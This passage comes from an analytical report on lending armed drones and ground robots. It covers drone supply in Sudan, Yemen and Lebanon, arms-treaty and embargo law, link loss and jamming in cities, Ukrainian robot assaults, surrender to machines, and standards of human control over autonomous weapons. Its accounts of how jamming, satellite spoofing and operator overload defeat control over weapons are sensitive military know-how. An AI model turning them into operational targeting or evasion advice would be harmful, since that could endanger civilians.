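Sudan's army uses foreign drones too. Analysts found wreckage in Darfur and Kordofan consistent with the Turkish Bayraktar Akinci, though the UN mission's inquiry into the army's suppliers is at an early stage. Eurasia Review's *Sudan’s Drone War Harms Civilians* reports that the army also has Iranian drones. On 20 March 2026, army strikes hit the teaching hospital in Ed Daein, East Darfur, killing 70 people and wounding 146.

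The fighting and the RSF's drones have since moved east. In December 2025 the drones hit a kindergarten in Kalogi, South Kordofan, then the rescuers and a hospital, killing 114 people. Amnesty International investigated nine RSF strikes in and around the army-held city of El Obeid between June and August 2026. The strikes killed 37 civilians, and Amnesty found no military objective near the sites. The RSF blamed the army for civilian casualties in the city, without offering evidence.

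Across Sudan, drones killed more than 1,100 civilians in the first half of 2026, according to UN figures in Arab News' *Sudan drone strike on UN, aid worker residence wounds several*. By the end of October, the UN had counted over 2,200 civilian deaths for the year, nearly three-quarters of them linked to drones.

### Iranian supply to the Houthis and Hezbollah

Iran has relied more on parts and training than on foreign crews. The Houthis, an armed group that controls the Yemeni capital Sanaa and much of the north, presented their Qasef-1 attack drone in 2017 as their own design. In January 2018 the UN's experts on Yemen reported that it was virtually identical to Iran's Ababil-T, and concluded that the material for assembling it had come from Iran.

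Supplies have continued. In July 2025 Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis intercepted about 750 tons of weapons and equipment. US Central Command said the cargo was Iranian and included hundreds of drone engines. Iran denied this. A group that imports engines can probably build airframes itself, but still depends on outside suppliers for the part that is hardest to make.

In 2024 UN experts reported that Houthi fighters had travelled on false passports to train in Iran, Lebanon and Iraq. The experts doubted that the group could develop and produce its more complex weapons without foreign help.

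Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, followed a similar path. After it flew a drone deep into Israel in October 2012, its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said that Iran had made the aircraft and Hezbollah's own specialists had assembled it in Lebanon. By February 2022 he claimed that the group manufactured drones itself. He may have exaggerated, but Hezbollah clearly had crews who could operate drones. In October 2024 one of its drones killed four soldiers at an Israeli army base near Binyamina.

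The Houthis depend on Iranian parts, but Iran does not necessarily pick their targets. American officials said in 2015 that the Houthis had seized Sanaa the year before against Iran's advice. In February 2024 the Houthis fired missiles at the Star Iris, a ship carrying maize to Iran. They may have acted on poor intelligence rather than in defiance of Iran, but it seems unlikely that Tehran chose the target.

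There is also evidence of closer direction. In December 2023 the White House said Iran was "deeply involved" in planning Houthi attacks on commercial ships in the Red Sea and was supplying intelligence for them. An Iranian deputy foreign minister replied that the Houthis acted on their own decisions. Both statements could be largely true, because a sponsor that tells a crew where ships are can influence its choices without giving an order.

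A group may also claim an attack that it did not carry out. The Houthis said they had carried out the drone and missile attack on Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais in September 2019. The UN's experts concluded that they had not, partly because the weapons probably lacked the range to reach the sites from Houthi territory. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. If Iran was responsible, the Houthis were covering for their sponsor by claiming its attack.

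### What the Arms Trade Treaty and UN embargoes require

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, does not ban states from arming non-state groups as such. It bars them from authorising a transfer that would break a Security Council embargo, or one where they know the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed at civilians. For other exports, the state must assess the risk that the arms will be used to commit or facilitate a serious violation of international humanitarian law. It must refuse the export if that risk is still overriding after safeguards are considered.

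The Arms Trade Treaty covers combat aircraft and missiles, which can include armed drones. It also regulates exports of parts in a form that lets the receiver assemble such weapons, so a state cannot avoid the rules by sending a drone as a kit. The treaty does not cover trainers or hired pilots, because it regulates only arms.

The treaty binds only states that have joined it. Iran and Russia have not signed, while the UAE, Turkey and the United States have signed without ratifying. China joined in 2020, so it has to assess the drones it now exports to the UAE, but the treaty's export rules do not bind the UAE if it passes the drones on. Bulgaria has faced this problem with simpler weapons: in November 2024, Bulgarian mortar shells that had been sold to the UAE's armed forces turned up in a convoy into Darfur that was also carrying a Colombian contractor's passport.

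Security Council embargoes bind every UN member, whether or not it has joined the treaty, and they often cover training and personnel as well as equipment. The embargo on the Houthis bars states from providing them with training or armed mercenaries. The UN's experts on Libya counted Turkish training courses, including ones in diving and abseiling, as violations of the embargo there. A 2006 resolution requires states to prevent arms supplies to Lebanon that neither the Lebanese government nor the UN force there has authorised, which rules out Iranian drones for Hezbollah.

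The arms embargo on Sudan covers only Darfur. A state that delivers a drone to the RSF in Nyala breaks it, but a delivery for use around El Obeid, outside Darfur, might not. The UN mission wants the Security Council to extend the embargo to the whole country. Even where the embargo does not apply, states have other duties. *Outside forces fuel Sudan war, new report finds* (Global Issues, 2026) reports the mission's view that states linked to the supply chains must exercise due diligence. All states must also refrain from helping parties violate international humanitarian law. Separate legal tests determine whether a sponsor is responsible for a particular strike.

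The United Nations panel called the Libyan embargo "totally ineffective". In June 2020 three Turkish frigates stopped a European naval mission from inspecting a cargo ship, which then secretly unloaded at Misrata. Turkey, Jordan and the UAE gave the panel no detailed answers about supply chains. States can keep supplying weapons despite a binding Security Council resolution, particularly when they have allies on the Council.

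### Why a sponsor may not get its drones back

Unlike an allied army, an armed group that borrows drones may have no chain of command, no storage depot and no government that will want to borrow again. Its commander can refuse to return the drones. A sponsor that denies sending them cannot easily demand them back in public or send inspectors to count them.

An armed group may not know where its weapons are. Middle East Eye describes a report which found that the breakdown of command in Sudan had let arms leak from both the RSF's and the army's stocks into neighbouring countries. Machine guns were on sale in Chadian markets and on Facebook. A large drone is harder to sell than a machine gun, but its camera, radio or munitions may be as easy to sell. One-way attack drones are a simpler problem because a successful strike destroys them.

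An embargo can also make it harder for a state to take its drones back. When the UAE flew its nine Wing Loongs from Libya to Egypt, the UN's experts recorded the departure as a further violation, because the embargo covered arms leaving Libya as well as arriving. They also treated every landing by a foreign military aircraft as a violation, even if it arrived empty. After the October 2020 ceasefire required foreign forces to leave, the experts recognised that it would be inappropriate to report flights removing equipment. They suggested that governments announce such flights in advance, which would be difficult for a sponsor that had always denied being in Libya.

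The UAE could move its drones because it had apparently kept control of them. A sponsor that wants to be able to take its drones back would therefore do better to send its own crews and keep the drones at its own base, although it would then find it harder to deny choosing the targets. Iran's approach makes its support harder to withdraw, because people who have learned to build and fly the drones keep those skills even if Tehran stops shipping engines.

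## What fighting in a city does to control

No matter who operates a lent robot, they can control it only while their commands reach it. Buildings, tunnels and jamming break radio links, and a city also interferes with satellite navigation. Some remedies keep every decision with a person, while others let the robot continue on its own.

### How a city breaks the link

The radio signals that carry live video travel in nearly straight lines and weaken sharply when they pass through concrete or steel. An aerial drone can climb to get a clear path to its operator, but a ground robot's antenna may be only a metre above the road, so turning one corner can put a building in the way. Signals also bounce off walls, and copies that arrive at slightly different times can cancel each other out, so the video may fail in one spot and return two metres further on.

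Soil and rock absorb radio signals even more strongly. A robot may lose contact at the first bend in a tunnel, or in a basement.

Jammers add noise on the frequencies a robot uses. In open air a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 100 metres from the robot reaches it with a signal 100 times stronger than that of an equally powerful control station a kilometre away. A jammer mainly affects receivers close to it. If it is near the robot, the operator's commands may not get through while the robot's video still reaches the operator, who can then watch the robot but cannot stop it.

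Navigation satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, and their signals are very weak by the time they reach a street. Tall buildings hide some satellites, and reflections can shift the calculated position by tens of metres. An enemy can also jam the signals or broadcast false ones. A wrong position would defeat a lender's area limits, because the gun might stay on outside the permitted zone or switch off inside it.

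A machine that loses its control link can endanger people far from the fighting. According to a news summary published with Defence Blog's *Robots replace infantry in Ukraine’s Kharkiv offensive*, Russian jamming caused Ukrainian operators to lose control of a sea drone in the Black Sea, and it drifted into Romanian waters and exploded in the civilian port of Constanța.

### Restoring the link or doing without it

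The table sets out the main responses to a broken link and the decisions that each one gives to the machine.

| Response | Main weakness in a city | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Relay on a drone, a roof or another robot | The enemy can destroy or jam it | Nothing new |
| Fibre-optic cable | Rubble and vehicles can snag or cut it | Nothing new |
| Onboard navigation | Smoke, dust and collapsed buildings can confuse it | Which way to go |
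| Onboard target tracking | The target may disappear from view or surrender | How to follow a target that a person chose |
| Onboard target selection | Civilians and their vehicles may resemble the target profile | What to attack |

Ukrainian crews used relays in the best-documented robot attack inside a city. In late February 2026, Russian soldiers were storing ammunition and sheltering a drone team in a thick-walled school in Kupiansk, with nets over the windows against drones. Deccan Herald reports that a company of Ukraine's Khartiia Corps sent in ground robots at night, during a snowstorm. The drivers and pilots sat in a city far from the front, and relays carried their video and commands. One robot fired rockets to force the soldiers away from the windows. Two others drove up to or into the building and exploded. The building collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside, according to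 the company's commander, Lieutenant Andrii Kopach.

The Kupiansk attack is good evidence that people can direct an urban assault from a great distance without letting the machines choose targets. But the crews had one building to reach and time to prepare. A robot clearing a street house by house would need its relays to move with it, and losing one relay could cut off every robot beyond it.

Fibre-optic cable carries commands as light, which radio jamming cannot affect. The vehicle usually carries the spool and lays the cable behind it. In December 2024, Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Conducts Attack with Solely UGVs and FPV Drones* reported that Ukraine's General Staff had finished testing aerial drones controlled this way. A ground robot's cable lies in the road, where a tank track or a falling wall can cut it.

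A robot with onboard navigation uses cameras, laser scanners and motion sensors to estimate where it is and find a way round obstacles. From 2018 to 2021 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in its Subterranean Challenge, a competition in tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. Each team had one human supervisor. Some robots dropped small radio relays as they went, explored alone beyond the last one, and came back into range to report. They were looking for objects such as backpacks, so a wrong turn only wasted time.

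The choice of route matters more when a robot carries explosives. 24tv.ua's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* describes a Ukrainian tactic called Griffon, in which heavy drones set ground robots down more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines, and the robots then move autonomously towards assigned targets. In a city, a person might pick a lawful target and the software might send the robot past people queuing for water. The crew could mark such places as forbidden beforehand, but only if they knew about them.

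Target-tracking software steers an aerial drone at the end of an attack, when the drone dives behind buildings or trees and its link to the operator is most likely to fail. The operator marks a target on the video, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. With gains that large, crews facing heavy jamming will probably use the software whenever they can get it.

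A person chooses the target only as long as the tracking software follows the same object. Suppose an operator locks on to a military lorry, the link fails, and the lorry passes behind a block of flats just before a similar lorry comes out on the other side. If the drone attacks the second lorry, its software has in effect selected a target, although nobody intended to use an autonomous weapon. A designer can prevent this by making the drone abort when it loses sight of the target, but more attacks will then fail. A borrower would need to know which behaviour the lender had chosen.

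### What Ukraine's mission counts include

Ukraine has used ground robots in combat on a much larger scale than any other country has reported. The number of missions per month has risen quickly, but most are deliveries. *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) reports 2,931 missions for November 2025, most of them for logistics. *Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports 9,072 for March 2026 and 25,143 for August, and labels all of them logistics and evacuation.

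Deccan Herald described the 9,000 missions in March as the work of robots carrying explosives, machine guns or other weapons, which contradicts the ministry's label. That label may not be exact either. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's earlier announcement, *Over 7,000 missions in January*, called that month's total "combat and logistics missions", so the monthly totals may include a few attacks.

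The newest monthly total is 31,398 ground drone missions, for October 2026. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that the vast majority were simple supply runs, although the robots also carried out strikes, laid mines and launched drones. Units log each successful mission and earn points to spend on equipment, so they have good reason to report every delivery. The totals do not show how many robots failed to arrive.

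Another official figure does not fit the series. According to UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026), units reported nearly 168,000 ground-robot supply missions between March and the end of September. The ministry's monthly totals from March to August add up to about 96,000. Units would have had to complete some 72,000 missions in September to make up the difference, more than twice October's record. The two systems probably count different things. For example, one may count each delivery on a trip separately.

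Assaults are a very small share of ground robot missions. In September 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* put the number of assaults by robots with gun turrets in the dozens and described them as remotely operated. One company of the 3rd Assault Brigade had already claimed more than 100 robot attacks by mid-April, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP*. That figure probably includes robots that blow themselves up. Even a thousand attacks would be less than 1 per cent of the roughly 112,000 missions from January to August.

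### Assaults with ground robots

In the first week of December 2024, the Khartiia Brigade attacked a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground and aerial drones. The planners had a week to prepare and half expected to fail. Mak, Matviienko and Lastovyria (2025), in *Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine*, report that about 30 drones took part, including half a dozen ground robots with explosives or machine guns. Every machine had its own pilot, and the pilots worked from different places while watching a shared video feed. The operation needed just under 100 soldiers in all.

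The planners paid as much attention to the ground as to the enemy. They rehearsed three times and mapped exact routes from detailed aerial images, which they had to update almost daily because one rainstorm could change the terrain. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones* reports that mud stopped one explosive robot on the way to its target and a machine-gun robot on the way back. According to the brigade, Russian jamming did not bring down any drones, but the brigade concluded that it needed to manage its drones' communications better.

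After the robots attacked at Lyptsi, infantry moved in and secured the position. The position was beside a large forest, where trees blocked the view until an explosion cleared some of them. Trees and mud cause some of the same difficulties as walls and rubble, but this was not an urban battle.

Russian soldiers surrendered to ground robots in the Kharkiv region in summer 2025. After losing men in two failed attempts to storm the position, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade sent four remotely controlled robots, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, while an aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way. One robot blew up the entrance to the Russian bunker, and another stopped outside. The soldiers inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender and held it up. Two of them came out and walked to the Ukrainian lines. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to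 robots* places the bunker in a treeline and reports that Ukrainian infantry entered only after the surrender.

A similar surrender in January 2026 may have involved a more autonomous machine. Three Russian soldiers, one covered in blood, left a building and surrendered to an armed robot, according to Hambling (2026), in *The Advance of Robots on the Ukrainian Front*. RTÉ places the incident in Zaporizhzhia. The robot's manufacturer, DevDroid, released video of the surrender. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) describes the robot as autonomous, including in engaging targets. But footage of soldiers lying down in front of a robot cannot show whether software or a distant operator controlled the gun.

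The largest reported robot assault seems to have failed. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) traces the story to Russian channels, which say Ukraine sent 28 ground robots against positions near Lyman. A Ukrainian website dates the attack to 28 October. Eighteen reportedly carried pairs of anti-tank launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight were packed with explosives. The Russians say they spotted the robots and stopped them with aerial drones, and pro-Russian sources say all 28 were destroyed.

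By 6 November the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack. The exact location is also uncertain, and nothing in the reports indicates that it was in a town. If the Russian account is right, aerial drones defeated the robots without needing to break their control links, so a cable or a better radio would not have helped much.

Ground robots still need people nearby, even when they hold a position. The Lowy Institute mentions a machine-gun robot that reportedly held one for about 45 days, but most ground robots last about a day before their batteries run out or the enemy destroys them, so soldiers must come forward to change the batteries. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says that remote operation does not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, though it does mean the operator survives if the robot is destroyed. A lender that sent six robots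 should therefore expect to send many people with them.

### Explosive vehicles in Gaza City

Israel used uncrewed vehicles in a much more heavily built-up area during its 2025 offensive in Gaza City. Its forces filled old M113 armoured personnel carriers with explosives, moved them into streets and set them off from a distance. Palestinians call these vehicles "booby-trapped robots". They were closer to very large remotely placed bombs than to the Ukrainian machines, and some accounts describe bulldozers towing them into position.

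Israeli accounts describe the vehicles as a way to open routes and set off Hamas's hidden explosives without risking soldiers. Palestinian officials and human rights groups describe them as a way to demolish neighbourhoods. Gaza's Hamas-run media office counted more than 80 detonations in about three weeks of August, or roughly four a day. In September the Geneva-based group Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor estimated that the army was exploding about 15 vehicles and destroying around 300 homes a day. The rate was perhaps higher because the offensive had intensified. Reuters later investigated and reported that each vehicle carried one to three tonnes of explosives.

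The main legal problem with these vehicles is that a charge of a tonne or more can bring down homes that the operator cannot see into. Better autonomy would not have solved this, and nobody has shown that the vehicles chose their own targets. An attacker may have a sound military reason to destroy a booby-trapped building but must still establish who is sheltering in the flats next door. The vehicle's camera shows the street, so the operator needs to get that information from other sources before the vehicle sets off.

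The remote link may have made it harder to notice civilians. Soldiers entering a street might hear voices or see washing on a balcony. Sending a vehicle instead protects the soldiers but removes that chance. The rule on precautions would require the attacker to make up for the loss by other feasible means, such as watching the block from a drone for several hours.

### How many machines one person can supervise

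Each drone at Lyptsi needed about three soldiers, counting planners and support staff. Many plans for robot forces assume the opposite, with more robots than soldiers. Humann and Pollard's 2019 review of 24 experimental studies, cited by Müller and colleagues, found that one person can control four to eight robots. The limits come from people's attention, how fast they make decisions and how well they perform under stress. INTERACT, the European project on shared control stations, therefore capped its station at four vehicles to avoid overloading operators, even in stressful situations.

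DARPA's OFFSET programme seemed to show that one person could manage far more machines. It aimed to have swarms of up to 250 small drones and ground robots support infantry in cities. In the final trial, at an army training site at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a single "swarm commander" used a virtual-reality display to direct one team's 110 drones and 30 ground vehicles, plus up to 50 simulated ones.

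The commander chose a tactic, such as surrounding a building, and software assigned robots to it and planned their routes. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues used body-worn sensors to estimate the commander's workload, combining mental effort, seeing, hearing, speaking and physical activity into one score. The score often crossed the threshold for overload, usually for a few minutes at a time, but the commander still completed the missions. Adams and her colleagues concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots.

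That conclusion is fair for the task tested, but it does not overturn the limit of four to eight. The OFFSET commander managed a group's movements and searches, and the robots did not fire live weapons at people. The trial also used far fewer than 250 real machines. Even if overload lasts only a few minutes, an attack can begin and end in that time.

Later combat use has been on a smaller scale. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used swarm software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones and sometimes with as many as eight. People chose the target, and the drones then coordinated the timing of their strikes. This requires fewer pilots, but they no longer control when each drone strikes.

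The number of decisions the operator must make matters more than the number of robots. If each robot finds a possible target every five minutes, and the operator needs one minute to check it properly, four robots would take up 48 minutes of every hour. Eight would need 96 minutes, so the operator would have to check less carefully or let some targets go. A lender could limit this by setting a maximum number of armed robots per operator, and lowering it for crowded streets. States have set different standards for the human judgement required, but an overloaded operator would struggle to meet any demanding one.

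### How a person surrenders to a machine

Long before the war in Ukraine, Iraqi soldiers surrendered to a remotely piloted drone during the 1991 Gulf War, according to Articles of War's *Surrender as a Weapon* (2026). The law does not require the person who accepts a surrender to be present. Additional Protocol I forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

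A surrendering soldier has to make the intention to surrender clear. In *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023) explain that the usual signs are laying down weapons and raising both hands. A soldier taken by surprise may raise his hands while still carrying a weapon. A white flag is less clear because it traditionally signals a wish to negotiate. Once the intention to surrender is absolutely clear, the attacker must stop firing immediately.

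Ukraine has a procedure for surrendering to a drone, run through a programme called "I Want to Live". A Russian soldier contacts a hotline, goes to an agreed place and raises his hands when a drone arrives. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, and he follows it to Ukrainian troops.

Lawyers disagree about when that surrender takes effect. On the stricter view, soldiers on the ground cannot surrender to an aircraft, because its crew cannot take them into custody. American Apache helicopter pilots in Iraq received legal advice to that effect, then killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) argues for judging each case on its circumstances. It compares the drone's operator to a lone infantryman who has gone to meet a group of prisoners and lead them back. On this view, the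 Russian has surrendered once he follows the drone's directions, whether or not the drone is armed.

The comparison is persuasive for a surrender that both sides have arranged. It is weaker in a street battle, where the operator may not know whether a man in a doorway has armed comrades behind him. The U.S. military's manual requires that accepting the surrender be feasible, which includes taking custody safely, but it does not let a force refuse because guarding or caring for prisoners would be inconvenient. An operator with no infantry nearby could therefore keep the robot at a distance and wait, but could not shoot a soldier who had clearly surrendered just because nobody was free to take him prisoner.

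A ground robot has an advantage over an aircraft here because it can stop outside a door and stay there, as the one in the Kharkiv region did, though its low camera may give a poor view. That robot's only weapon was an explosive charge that would have destroyed it, so its operator had a simple choice between detonating and waiting. A robot with a machine gun gives its operator more choices, and perhaps more chances to mistake a sudden movement for a threat.

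Wounded people may be unable to signal, but the law also protects them if their wounds leave them defenceless. At Kupiansk, one Russian crawled out of the collapsed school, and an aerial drone killed him. Deccan Herald does not describe his injuries or say whether he tried to surrender. He was probably a lawful target if he could still fight, but the attack was unlawful if he was helpless and the operator could see it. The operator might have had only a few seconds of video to judge from.

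### If the link drops during a surrender

Suppose two soldiers come out of a block of flats with their hands up in front of a lent robot, and its link to its operator fails. The attacker still has the same legal duties. Laurie Blank argues in an essay summarised in Chicago Journal of International Law's *Law of War and Armed Conflict* that the law applies whatever technology an army has lost. If the operator saw the raised hands, the two soldiers remain protected, and the crew should warn every nearby unit that might attack them.

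When the operator loses the picture, the robot's behaviour depends on settings somebody chose earlier. A remotely operated robot that makes its weapon safe and stays still would not harm the soldiers. But they might not realise that nobody was watching, and could be left standing in the open under both sides' drones. If they ran indoors, an operator who regained the picture a minute later might think they were escaping. It would be wrong to treat that as an escape without better evidence.

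Other settings are more dangerous to people who are surrendering. An explosive robot set to detonate when it loses its link, so that it can't be captured, could kill the people surrendering to it. A drone with target tracking might continue towards a soldier who raised his hands after the operator had marked him. Whether that attack was lawful would probably depend on what the operator could have foreseen and prevented when committing the drone. An autonomous weapon that targets people might keep firing because its sensors had not detected the surrender.

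Crews can prepare for this by having a robot show a light or play a recorded message telling people to stay where they are, and by having a second drone on a separate link keep watching. Whoever operates the robots should also avoid using tracking or autonomous modes against people who might be about to surrender, which could mean everyone in a surrounded building.

A loan can also make it unclear who should collect prisoners. The lender's operator may be the only person who has seen the surrender, while the borrower's infantry are the only people close enough to take custody. Under the Third Geneva Convention, the duties to protect prisoners and move them out of danger begin as soon as the prisoners fall into the enemy's power. The loan agreement should specify which state takes custody and give the operator a way to contact the nearest platoon directly, without relying on the robot's own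 link.

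## What human control requires and who exercises it

After a robot loses its communications link, it can act only on decisions people made beforehand about its design and what it was allowed or forbidden to do. States disagree about whether such decisions amount to human control over an attack, and about how closely a person must follow the attack while the link still works. A lender and a receiver may therefore hold the same robot to different standards.

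### Three standards

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took it up. Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, says the phrase concerns human involvement throughout the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that some people would go further and require a person to be able to step in and deactivate the weapon at any step. That would rule out any weapon that nobody can recall after launch.

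The United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided missiles do not meet, let alone unguided shells. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive on these weapons in 2023.

That directive instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz takes this to mean an informed human decision before force is used. A person need not approve each strike or be able to stop it. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this wording from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

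The UN experts' 2025 draft used a third phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines parts of the other two. This phrase lets the amount of control vary with the place and the task, so a robot in a market would need more control than a mine on the deep seabed. But somebody still has to decide what each context requires. The experts' 2023 report was more concrete. According to Deveraux's summary, it told states to limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and to train its operators.

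Suppose a commander sends a robot down a street for an hour to attack armoured vehicles, with no communications link to it. The strict version of meaningful human control would forbid this. The American standard could allow it if the commander understood the weapon and had good grounds to expect lawful results. Under the UN experts' wording, it would probably depend on whether people still lived on the street.

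A receiver with a stricter standard of human control than the lender's can leave the autonomous mode off. A looser standard is harder for the lender to deal with, because the receiver may want to use a mode that the lender's own soldiers could not. The lender would have to lock that mode before delivery or get the receiver to promise not to use it.

### Where people can exercise control

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison, Goussac and colleagues, 2020), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, groups the means of control into limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and human supervision. The table applies this scheme to a robot that a lender has handed to the receiver's crew. The last two columns are inferences.

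| Point of control | Place in the scheme | What the lender decides | What the receiver decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Makes the other limits possible | What the robot can recognise, and where to test it | Whether to test it again in local conditions |
| Authorisation | Applies the limits to one mission | Which kinds of mission the loan allows | Whether to use the robot on a given day |
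| Type of target | Limit on the weapon | The widest permitted list | Whether to shorten the list |
| Area and time | Limit on the weapon | The outer boundary and longest running time | A smaller area and shorter time for each mission |
| Civilians nearby | Limit on the surroundings | Perhaps a ban on use in inhabited areas | Warnings, cordons and the time of day |
| Supervision | Human supervision | The design of the screen and alarms | Who watches, and how many robots each person watches |
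| Abort | Human supervision | Whether a stop command exists, and whether the lender keeps one too | When to use it |

The receiver makes most of the decisions that depend on what is happening in the street, while the lender makes most of those that depend on knowing the software. The main difficulty with splitting control this way is that neither can do the other's part well.

ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that machine-learning software can fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data. Its example is software trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Germany or Russia. A lender might therefore test its robot thoroughly on a training ground at home and still know little about how it would classify burnt-out buses in the receiver's city. The receiver knows its own city but may not be able to see the test results, let alone retrain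 the software.

Limits on target, area and time work best together. The American CAPTOR mine, for example, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It did not target surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. CNAS rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low, although nobody supervised the mine.

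LOCAAS, a small flying weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War, had a similar list of approved targets but a much larger search area. It could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link would have let an operator check its targets, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to attack.

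The danger to civilians depends heavily on how large an area the robots cover and how long they operate. If a robot passes 200 civilian vehicles an hour and mistakes one in a thousand for a military target, it will make a mistake about once every five hours. Six such robots working for ten hours would make about 12 mistakes, even though the software would identify 99.9 per cent of civilian vehicles correctly. A receiver that cut the mission to one hour, or used one robot in a street without traffic, would reduce the danger more than most software updates could.

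Controls on the surroundings are the hardest to apply in a city. An army can warn residents and close a road, but some people cannot leave, and others come back for food or relatives. The receiver has to check just before activation that the street is still empty, and not rely on the previous day's evacuation.

Supervising a robot or aborting its mission requires a working link and a person with time to use it. People outside the unit using the robot may also be able to stop it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs American agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. An American unit that borrowed a robot would therefore need Washington's approval for any stop command the foreign manufacturer kept. This provision does not mention stop commands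 held by allied governments.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last reissued in January 2023. It applies to the design, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not to mines or unarmed robots. It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each strike. Horowitz says the drafters left the phrase out on purpose.

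All weapons under the directive must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must finish an attack within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If they can't, they must break it off or request more instructions. The screens and controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an "acceptable" level, which the directive explicitly distinguishes from the lowest possible level.

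Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. At the later stage the officials check, among other things, that:

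- operators and commanders have shown in practice that they can exercise appropriate judgement with the weapon;
- technicians can reprogram it fast enough to correct unexpected behaviour;
- somebody is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures;
- lawyers have finished their review.

Some weapons are exempt from this review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no autonomous mode; one with that mode switched off still needs review. Supervised weapons that fire only at objects, not people, are also exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, or if they defend uncrewed vehicles. A supervised robot could therefore be fielded without senior review if it shot down drones attacking other robots, but not if it hunted tanks. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

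Approval covers a particular use. If the software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs approval again. A robot approved for attacking tanks in a desert would probably need a new review before American troops used it in a city.

This safeguard weakens once the robot is on loan. The directive binds the Pentagon's own organisations and does not require a foreign battalion to request a new review before moving the robot from farmland into a town. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the United States loses exclusive control of such weapons once they leave the country. An American lender could close the gap by listing the approved surroundings and targets in the loan agreement and requiring the receiver to ask before going beyond them.

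The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so it is difficult to tell how well the review works. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of related projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects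 were at an early stage, but monitoring matters a great deal for a machine that will be used in a place where its designers never tested it.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or limit the judgement of commanders and operators. Some members of Congress want to broaden the directive's scope. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would apply it to mission planning, where software may help draw up the list of targets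 long before any weapon is activated.

### Deveraux's rules for using the weapons

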